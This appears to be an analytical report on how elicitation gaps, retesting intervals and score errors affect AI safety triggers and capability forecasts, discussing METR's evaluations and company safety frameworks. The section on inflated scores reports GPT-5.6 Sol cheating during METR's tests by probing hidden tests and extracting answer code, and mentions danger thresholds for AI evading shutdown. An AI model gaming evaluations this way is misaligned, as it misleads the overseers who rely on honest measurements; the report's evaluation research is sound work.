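OpenAI scored highest on elicitation, at 90%, because it described several strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they accepted the need to match realistic attackers but gave no numbers, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic was the only company to set retesting intervals by both time and computing. Naver, a South Korean company, came close by promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less on retesting.

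Google DeepMind's policy became less exact while Stelling and colleagues were working. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but the next referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind still scored highest, at 50%, for monitoring changes outside the model. Ten companies scored 10% or less and generally tracked only what their models could do. Such a company could miss a fall in token prices that makes a 100-million-token attack affordable to many more people.

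These scores measure published promises, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires. But the promises have some legal force. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to submit a safety framework that meets set criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Companies therefore have a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, because a regulator can check whether a developer kept a sixfold buffer but can't easily check whether it left "headroom".

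### METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI's models

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explicitly allowed for later progress. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. It estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months and compared that with the capability each danger would require.

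METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models, and made a projection from each. It started every projection 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house by then. METR's worst case for each future date was the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable variations of the method would stay below 20 hours, and that 20 hours was still too short for either danger.

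METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. The model did worse in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in METR's own, with an estimated horizon under an hour. It had 32 million tokens per attempt but gained little beyond five million. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. If METR had also counted runs with cheating as successes, the estimate would have risen to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

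Errors in the starting point carry through to the forecast. Raising METR's worst case by the same 28% gives about 17 hours, which is still under 20. Counting the cheating runs too would raise it to about 26 hours, but METR had good reason to exclude them. The conclusion therefore holds under the most plausible correction, but by only about 3 hours.

METR's forecast also relied on an unverified assurance that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR warned that a breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend. It was reassured partly by experience that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, which gave it some extra margin that it did not try to quantify.

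### Calculating a trigger

METR's forecast covers models that OpenAI had yet to build. A trigger for one existing model can be lower-tech, provided that every new model gets its own test. It has to allow for what the evaluator missed, and for what people will learn to do with the same weights before anyone can respond:

$$T=\frac{D}{E\times 2^{m/d}}$$

*T* is the trigger and *D* is the danger level, both expressed as time horizons. *E* is the present elicitation gap, expressed as a multiple. The last term represents growth, where *m* is the number of months until the developer has run the next test and responded to it, and *d* is the number of months the same model's elicited horizon takes to double.

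All the inputs in the following example are assumptions. The danger level is 40 hours, the present gap is threefold, and the model's horizon doubles every 12 months as people find better ways to use it. The developer has nine months to cover: six until the next test, one to run it and two to put safeguards in place. The trigger is then

$$T=\frac{40}{3\times2^{9/12}}=\frac{40}{3\times1.68}\approx 8\text{ hours}$$

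A model that measures eight hours could already manage 24 with better elicitation, and would reach 40 just as the safeguards were ready.

The evidence for these inputs is thin. The only basis for the danger level is that it equals one working week. A threefold gap is close to the gain Lyptus Research found on hacking tasks when it raised the token budget, but AISI found a sevenfold gain from extra tokens, and METR found no clear gain from switching scaffolds. For the doubling time, METR's improvements to its GPT-4 scaffold retraced about a year of work and might have doubled the horizon, but the gain was not statistically significant.

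The gap matters most because its plausible range is so wide. Changing only that input gives:

| Present elicitation gap (assumed) | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 23 hours 47 minutes |
| Threefold | 7 hours 56 minutes |
| Sevenfold | 3 hours 24 minutes |

The calculation also leaves out ordinary measurement error. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends to 5 hours 50 minutes, about 2.2 times the central estimate. A cautious developer would therefore compare the top of the interval with the trigger. It is below the eight-hour trigger but above the one for a sevenfold gap, although the central estimate is below both.

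Smooth doubling is also a simplification, because improvements often arrive in steps. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A step like that could produce nine months of expected growth in a day.

### Testing more often or testing better

The formula helps to judge Anthropic's decision to replace three-monthly tests with six-monthly ones. With a 12-month doubling time, three more months add a factor of

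$$2^{3/12}\approx1.19$$

to the margin, which lowers the eight-hour trigger's equivalent by about 16%. An evaluator who assumes a threefold gap when the real gap is sevenfold makes an error of 2.3 times. If the longer interval allows much better elicitation, it is a good trade.

Better elicitation does not necessarily postpone the alarm. If the evaluator completely closes a threefold gap, a model that used to measure 8 hours now measures 24, but the trigger also rises from 8 hours to 24, so the same model sets off the alarm. The benefit is that the evaluator has measured the gap instead of guessing it.

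Less frequent testing is riskier when the developer keeps training. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for successive models on hacking tasks, three months bring about a 1.6-fold increase. A new model therefore needs a test when it is ready, even if no scheduled test is due. The first two versions of Anthropic's policy included a fourfold-compute rule to ensure this. In version 3.4, a new model gets its own analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable or risky.

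Any interval also has to include the time testing takes. In 2024, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of it becoming due. But it promised only to check "routinely" whether one was due, so the real interval could have been longer than seven months. A developer that uses a formula like the one above should count from the end of one test to when it finishes responding to the next.

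### False alarms and unclear results

A low trigger will sometimes go off too early. If the elicitation gap in the example turned out to be zero, the eight-hour trigger would be a third of what it should be, or about 1.6 doublings too low. METR has described two trends for new models, with doubling times of four and seven months. At those rates, the developer would introduce its safeguards 6 to 11 months before it needed to.

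The cost of being early depends on what the trigger sets off. Let *p* be the chance that the model really is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm that the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if

$$C<p\times r\times H\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{rH}$$

Suppose a danger would cause 1,000 units of harm. A filter that prevents half of that harm but causes 5 units itself is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A pause that prevents 80% but causes 200 units is worthwhile only above 25%. The two responses therefore need different triggers, with the filter starting while the evidence is still weak and the pause waiting for stronger evidence.

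Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. In explaining the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. The effect on users is harder to judge, since a classifier can also block biologists doing legitimate work.

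Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear-cut, but ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

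That delay is a strong reason to act on ambiguous results. A developer that waits for proof may get it only after replacing the model with a newer one, which people can already use. A developer can also relax a filter that proves unnecessary, but it can't reverse a biological attack. Anthropic applied its safeguards as a precaution when it could not rule out danger. It took a similar approach to automated research in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

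Precaution also has problems. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards that higher levels require. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the report's strongest security standard as "currently not possible". A company that can't do what a trigger requires will be tempted to interpret the test generously or rewrite the rule. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but chose to restructure the policy instead.

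Attaching easy responses to low triggers and disruptive ones, such as a pause, to high triggers would avoid much of this. But a company could keep adding easy safeguards and never decide that the evidence justifies a pause. To prevent that, it would have to state in advance which result would lead to a pause, and let an outside evaluator do the measuring.

### Once the weights are public

Everything so far assumes that the developer can still restrict the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. A developer that plans to publish them has to cover the whole period in which the model could add to the danger. If that is three years, and the other assumptions stay the same, the trigger becomes

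$$T=\frac{40}{3\times2^{36/12}}=\frac{40}{24}\approx 1\text{ hour }40\text{ minutes}$$

The threefold gap is probably too small in this case, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that releasing an ASL-3 model's weights or allowing unmoderated fine-tuning might make it difficult or impossible for the model to pass its safety tests. Three years may be too long, though, because an old model adds little once stronger ones are freely available, and steady doubling for that long is a bold assumption.

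Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, except that the developer doesn't choose the date. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore rely entirely on the nine-month calculation only if its security can stop the thieves it is worried about. After a release or a theft, governments, hospitals and software maintainers can still use a new test to learn what to prepare for.

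## Forecasting from a single evaluation

A company that sets a safety trigger uses an evaluation result to check whether one model has reached it. A forecaster uses the same kind of result to estimate when future models will reach some level, so an error in the starting score leads to an error in the predicted date.

### Two forecasts for one benchmark

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) forecast how AI agents would do a year later on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They compared six methods. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the model's Elo rating, and then predicted the score from that. (Elo ratings come from people choosing the better of two chatbots' answers.) Pimpale and colleagues fitted the methods to older models, checked the predictions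 against newer ones, and settled on a two-step version:

$$E(t)=a+bt,\qquad S(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\gamma E(t))}}$$

Here *t* is the release date, *E* is the Elo rating of the best models and *S* is the share of tasks solved. The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve that keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%.

The method extrapolates from whichever scores the forecaster enters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had several. Starace notes that Pimpale and colleagues reported 33% for it with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Anthropic got just under 50% with its own scaffold, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab got 57.4% with a system that uses more compute at test time.

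Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one for simple agents and one for the best available. The last column of the table gives the actual results. The 80.9% comes from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey, and the 76.4% comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard where nearly all models get only a command line.

| Elicitation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forecast for early 2026 | Best models of late 2025 |
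|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 55% | 76.4% |
| High | 62.2% | 85% | 80.9% |

The high-elicitation forecast was about four percentage points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was 21 points too low. The low-elicitation forecast and result used different scaffolds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large miss. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from letting models think for longer. Developers also trained tool use and reasoning into their models during 2025, so using a simple scaffold no longer meant low elicitation.

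The two lines were expected to stay 30 points apart, but the gap was less than five. This was only partly because scores were approaching 100%. The better scaffold also had a smaller effect on the odds of success (successes per failure), multiplying them by 3.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 1.3 for the late-2025 models.

Even so, the 33% alone would have badly misled a reader. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was typical of the best models at its release in October 2024, the low forecast implies that agents would reach 62.2% around June 2026. Agents had already reached that score before Pimpale and colleagues published their paper.

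The gap later narrowed further. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with only a command line, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. Some commercial scaffolds did worse than the command line alone. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the command line and 76.4% in Codex. The scaffold may not be the only cause, because the model worked for about seven minutes per task with the command line and under two in Codex.

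Forecasts made by judgement also depended on the starting score. For the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, seven points too high. Some respondents had started from 55%, the record when the survey opened, although OpenAI's o3 had since reached 71.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the record was 35%, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

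### What published papers measure

Many people take their starting point from academic papers, which often test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. The May version covered 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points. A September revision covered 18,574 papers, 12,668 of which allowed the comparison, and found a median gap of 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by roughly three-quarters of that amount.

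The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. For the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points. By all these estimates, the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, but the true gap could be a third of the headline figure.

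Weak elicitation may add to the problem, but it is hard to tell from what researchers report. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools described tool use. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested GPT-4o mini without tools.

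Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. Some researchers may also have tested a cheap model on purpose, or used good settings without reporting them. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were not significantly weaker than those in papers with positive ones, which counts against the idea that old models explain most of the reported failures.

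The audit also found that the gap was widening by about four index points a year. A forecaster who fits a trend to the results in published papers will therefore underestimate the frontier's rate of progress as well as its current level. Plotting each result at the model's release date instead of the paper's publication date removes much of this error.

### Turning one score into a range

A forecaster who knows the model and the test conditions can estimate how much ability the test missed. For time horizons, it is convenient to measure the elicitation gap in doublings. If *M* is the measured horizon and *G* is the gap, the horizon with better elicitation is

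$$T=M\times2^{G}$$

Suppose a model measures 8 hours, and the forecaster judges that the gap averages one doubling with a standard deviation of 0.8. If *G* follows a normal distribution, the median is 8 × 2, or 16 hours. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, which gives

$$8\times2^{\,1+1.28\times0.8}\approx33\text{ hours}$$

The 10th percentile is just under 8 hours. The mean is nearly 19 hours, higher than the median because each extra doubling adds more hours than the one before. If the danger level is 40 hours, there is about a 5% chance that the model has already reached it.

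This range covers only the elicitation gap. The 8 hours is itself an estimate, and METR's intervals at such lengths are wide. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. An interval that spans a factor of eight corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.77 doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.8^2+0.77^2}\approx1.1\text{ doublings}$$

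The median stays at 16 hours, but the 80% range widens to 6–43 hours, and the chance of having passed 40 hours rises to about 12%.

The top of this range would be difficult to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A second team that got better performance from the model might only learn that the model's time horizon was longer than the tasks can measure.

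### Evidence for the size of the gap

The average of one doubling and the spread of 0.8 are judgements. The gains cited in the previous section are 2.8 doublings (AISI), 1.8 (Lyptus Research), perhaps one (METR's GPT-4 scaffold) and roughly zero (METR's switch to commercial scaffolds), with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With those values, the forecast from the same 8-hour measurement has a median of 21 hours and a 90th percentile of about 60 hours.

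Four studies with different models and methods are far too few to settle the question, so a forecaster should give most weight to those that most resemble the test they are forecasting from. AISI's result is the best guide for a hacking test capped at 2.5 million tokens, while METR's near-zero result is more relevant to a software task with a generous budget.

Evidence about the particular model is better still. If its score was still rising as the token budget grew, that supports a larger estimate of the average gap. If a second team tried and failed to improve the score, that supports a smaller one. Starace's comparison helps in estimating the spread, because the same scaffold change had very different effects on different models, so even a good estimate of the average gap may be wrong for a new model.

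The evaluator's effort also affects the results. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less time on the others. Uneven effort can distort a trend by making the carefully tuned models look better relative to the rest than they should.

### How the gap moves a date

Now suppose that the measured horizon of the best models doubles every *d* days, and that better elicitation would always multiply it by *k*. Starting from a measured horizon of *M*₀, the two curves are

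$$M(t)=M_0\,2^{t/d},\qquad T(t)=k\,M_0\,2^{t/d}$$

The measured curve crosses a level *D* at time *d* log₂(*D*/*M*₀). Setting *T*(*t*) equal to *D* gives

$$t=d\log_2\frac{D}{kM_0}=d\log_2\frac{D}{M_0}-d\log_2 k$$

Real ability therefore crosses the level earlier by *d* log₂ *k*. This interval is the same for any level, and both curves have the same slope on a logarithmic scale.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. At 129 days, the shifts are:

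| Elicitation gap | Real crossing comes earlier by |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 129 days |
| Threefold | 204 days |
| Sevenfold | 362 days |

Faster progress makes the shift smaller. A threefold gap shifts the forecast by 165 days if the doubling time is 104 days, and by 250 days if it is 158. Uncertainty about the gap also carries over directly to the shift. If the gap averages one doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the median shift is 129 days and the 90th percentile is about 260.

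If the gap between measured and real ability changes over time, their growth rates also differ. If the gap grows by *c* doublings a year and measured ability grows by *s* doublings a year, real ability grows by *s* + *c*. A doubling time of 129 days is about 2.8 doublings a year. If the gap widened by half a doubling a year, the real rate would be about 3.3 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 110 days. AISI measured a widening gap on hacking tasks, where the trend was about 60% steeper with more tokens.

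SWE-bench Verified shows the reverse. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best models of late 2025, the odds of success rose 6.6-fold with simple scaffolds but only 2.6-fold with the best ones. Much of the apparent progress with simple scaffolds came from newer models doing what earlier models could already do with good scaffolds. A forecast that extended the simple-scaffold trend would have overestimated later models, even though its starting score was too low.

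### When to leave the score alone

A forecast of another result from the same kind of test doesn't need the correction. For example, the AI Digest's question about SWE-bench Verified concerned the best published score. A respondent who thought models could do better than their published scores had no reason to raise their forecast unless somebody was likely to publish the better result in time.

The correction can also cancel when the danger level comes from experience with measured scores. Suppose researchers notice that companies begin to hand over a certain kind of project to models that measure 8 hours on METR's test. These companies may be getting 16 hours' worth of ability out of the models, but a forecaster doesn't need to know that. The 8-hour line already includes the twofold gap, because

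$$k\,M(t)=k\times8\quad\text{whenever}\quad M(t)=8$$

The cancellation fails if the gap changes after the researchers set the line. If the gap changes from *k*₁ to *k*₂, the crossing moves earlier by *d* log₂(*k*₂/*k*₁). At the current pace, an increase from twofold to threefold would move the crossing about 75 days earlier.

When a danger level comes from reasoning about the world, a forecaster has to correct the model's score for the effect of the evaluator's scaffold before comparing the two. For example, if security experts conclude that an attack needs 40 hours of skilled work, that figure describes the attack and doesn't depend on any scaffold.

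A forecast of when a test result will trigger Anthropic's safeguards should use the score Anthropic's own testers are likely to get. To predict when its models could do the harm those safeguards are meant to prevent, the forecast should also add the gap between that score and what the models can later do.

### Forecasts that assume society will become cautious

Some forecasters expect governments and companies to slow AI development once models become clearly dangerous. If this slowdown depends on measured capability, it will come too late by the interval derived above. Suppose models become dangerous when they can do 40-hour tasks, and everyone slows down when a model is measured at 40 hours. With a threefold gap between measured and actual capability and a 129-day doubling time, models could already do 40-hour tasks 204 days earlier.

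The reaction also takes time. If governments and companies need *r* days after the danger level appears in a test, the unprotected period lasts

$$d\log_2 k+r$$

If *r* were 90 days, it would be 294 days, or almost ten months. Testing accounts for some of the delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and sometimes publishes much later. As of October 2026, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so a model could cross a threshold without an official published measurement.

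The gap also affects what happens during the slowdown. If development stops when the best model tests at 40 hours, users with better scaffolds could already get 120 hours out of it. A forecaster who assumed the world would pause at the threshold of danger would have placed the pause 1.6 doublings too early.

To avoid this, the forecaster can keep one curve for measured ability, which determines when people react, and another for real ability, which determines when harm becomes possible. The interval between harm becoming possible and people reacting disappears if the trigger is set low enough that its margin covers both the gap between the curves and the response time, as the formula in the previous section requires. The interval may also be shorter if people react to incidents, because an attack shows what a model can do in practice, whatever its test score. However, waiting for an attack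 means accepting some harm first.

Public concern may not follow capability closely. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This evidence covers one year and one poll question, and a year without a major disaster may be a poor guide to how people would respond to one.

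Other forecasts assume that neither governments nor companies will slow AI development. One is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when AI will outperform the best human programmers. This assumption makes the dates easier to interpret, but anyone who later adds a slowdown has to decide which curve triggers it.

### Scores that are too high

The calculations so far assume that a test mostly misses ability. Several common problems inflate scores instead, and they can be just as large.

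Cheating now causes some of the biggest errors. While METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. R&D World reports that excluding them gives a third estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

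Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the current pace. This gap is larger than any of the elicitation gaps in the table above. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, but it can understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly had there been no shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so better elicitation could change this result.

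Evaluators don't always catch cheating the first time. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Long tasks most affect the time horizons of strong models, so an unreviewed score could be well above the true one.

Models may also have seen a test's answers during training. Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers tried to keep its answers out of training data. Prior exposure to answers can't explain the whole drop, because the newer benchmark is also harder. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the newer benchmark covers four programming languages, while the older one covers only Python. A fairer check for exposure would compare scores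 on old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

Even an honest success on an unseen task may not be good enough for real use. SWE-bench counts a repair as successful if the software passes its tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written repairs that had passed, either for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. The best models of late 2025 scored 80.9%, so if the same share of their passing repairs were rejected, maintainers would accept about 40% of their repairs overall. However, maintainers also reject some human work, and in practice an agent could revise a repair after feedback.

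METR found a similar drop on other tasks when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It also warns that its human completion times come from people new to the task. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that person's work.

How much these problems matter depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The maintainers' objections count fully for an employer, whose staff have to maintain the code, but objections to style don't matter to an intruder, who only needs the code to work once. A score the system got by reading the answers would mislead both.

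A forecaster can include these errors in the same calculation. Suppose the errors inflate an 8-hour measurement by half a doubling on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting them from the earlier gap leaves an average gap of half a doubling, with a combined standard deviation of 0.94. The median falls from 16 hours to 11, and the 90th percentile from 33 to 26. The 10th percentile falls from nearly 8 hours to about 5, so the measured score could be well above what the model can do.

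None of this will work with stronger models unless the tests are harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated by February, several months before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A checklist for reading a score

1. Find the exact model version and its release date. Don't use the date of the paper.
2. Look for the scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and token budget. If they are missing, use a wider range.
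3. Check whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, and whether a second team tried to beat it.
4. Find out how the evaluators handled cheating, and how much the score changes if they handle it differently.
5. Ask whether the model could have seen the tasks in training.
6. Compare the test's standard of success with what the real user needs.
7. Decide whether the forecast is about a real ability or another test score, and add the elicitation gap only for a real ability.
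8. Give a median and a 90th percentile, and say which evidence set them.
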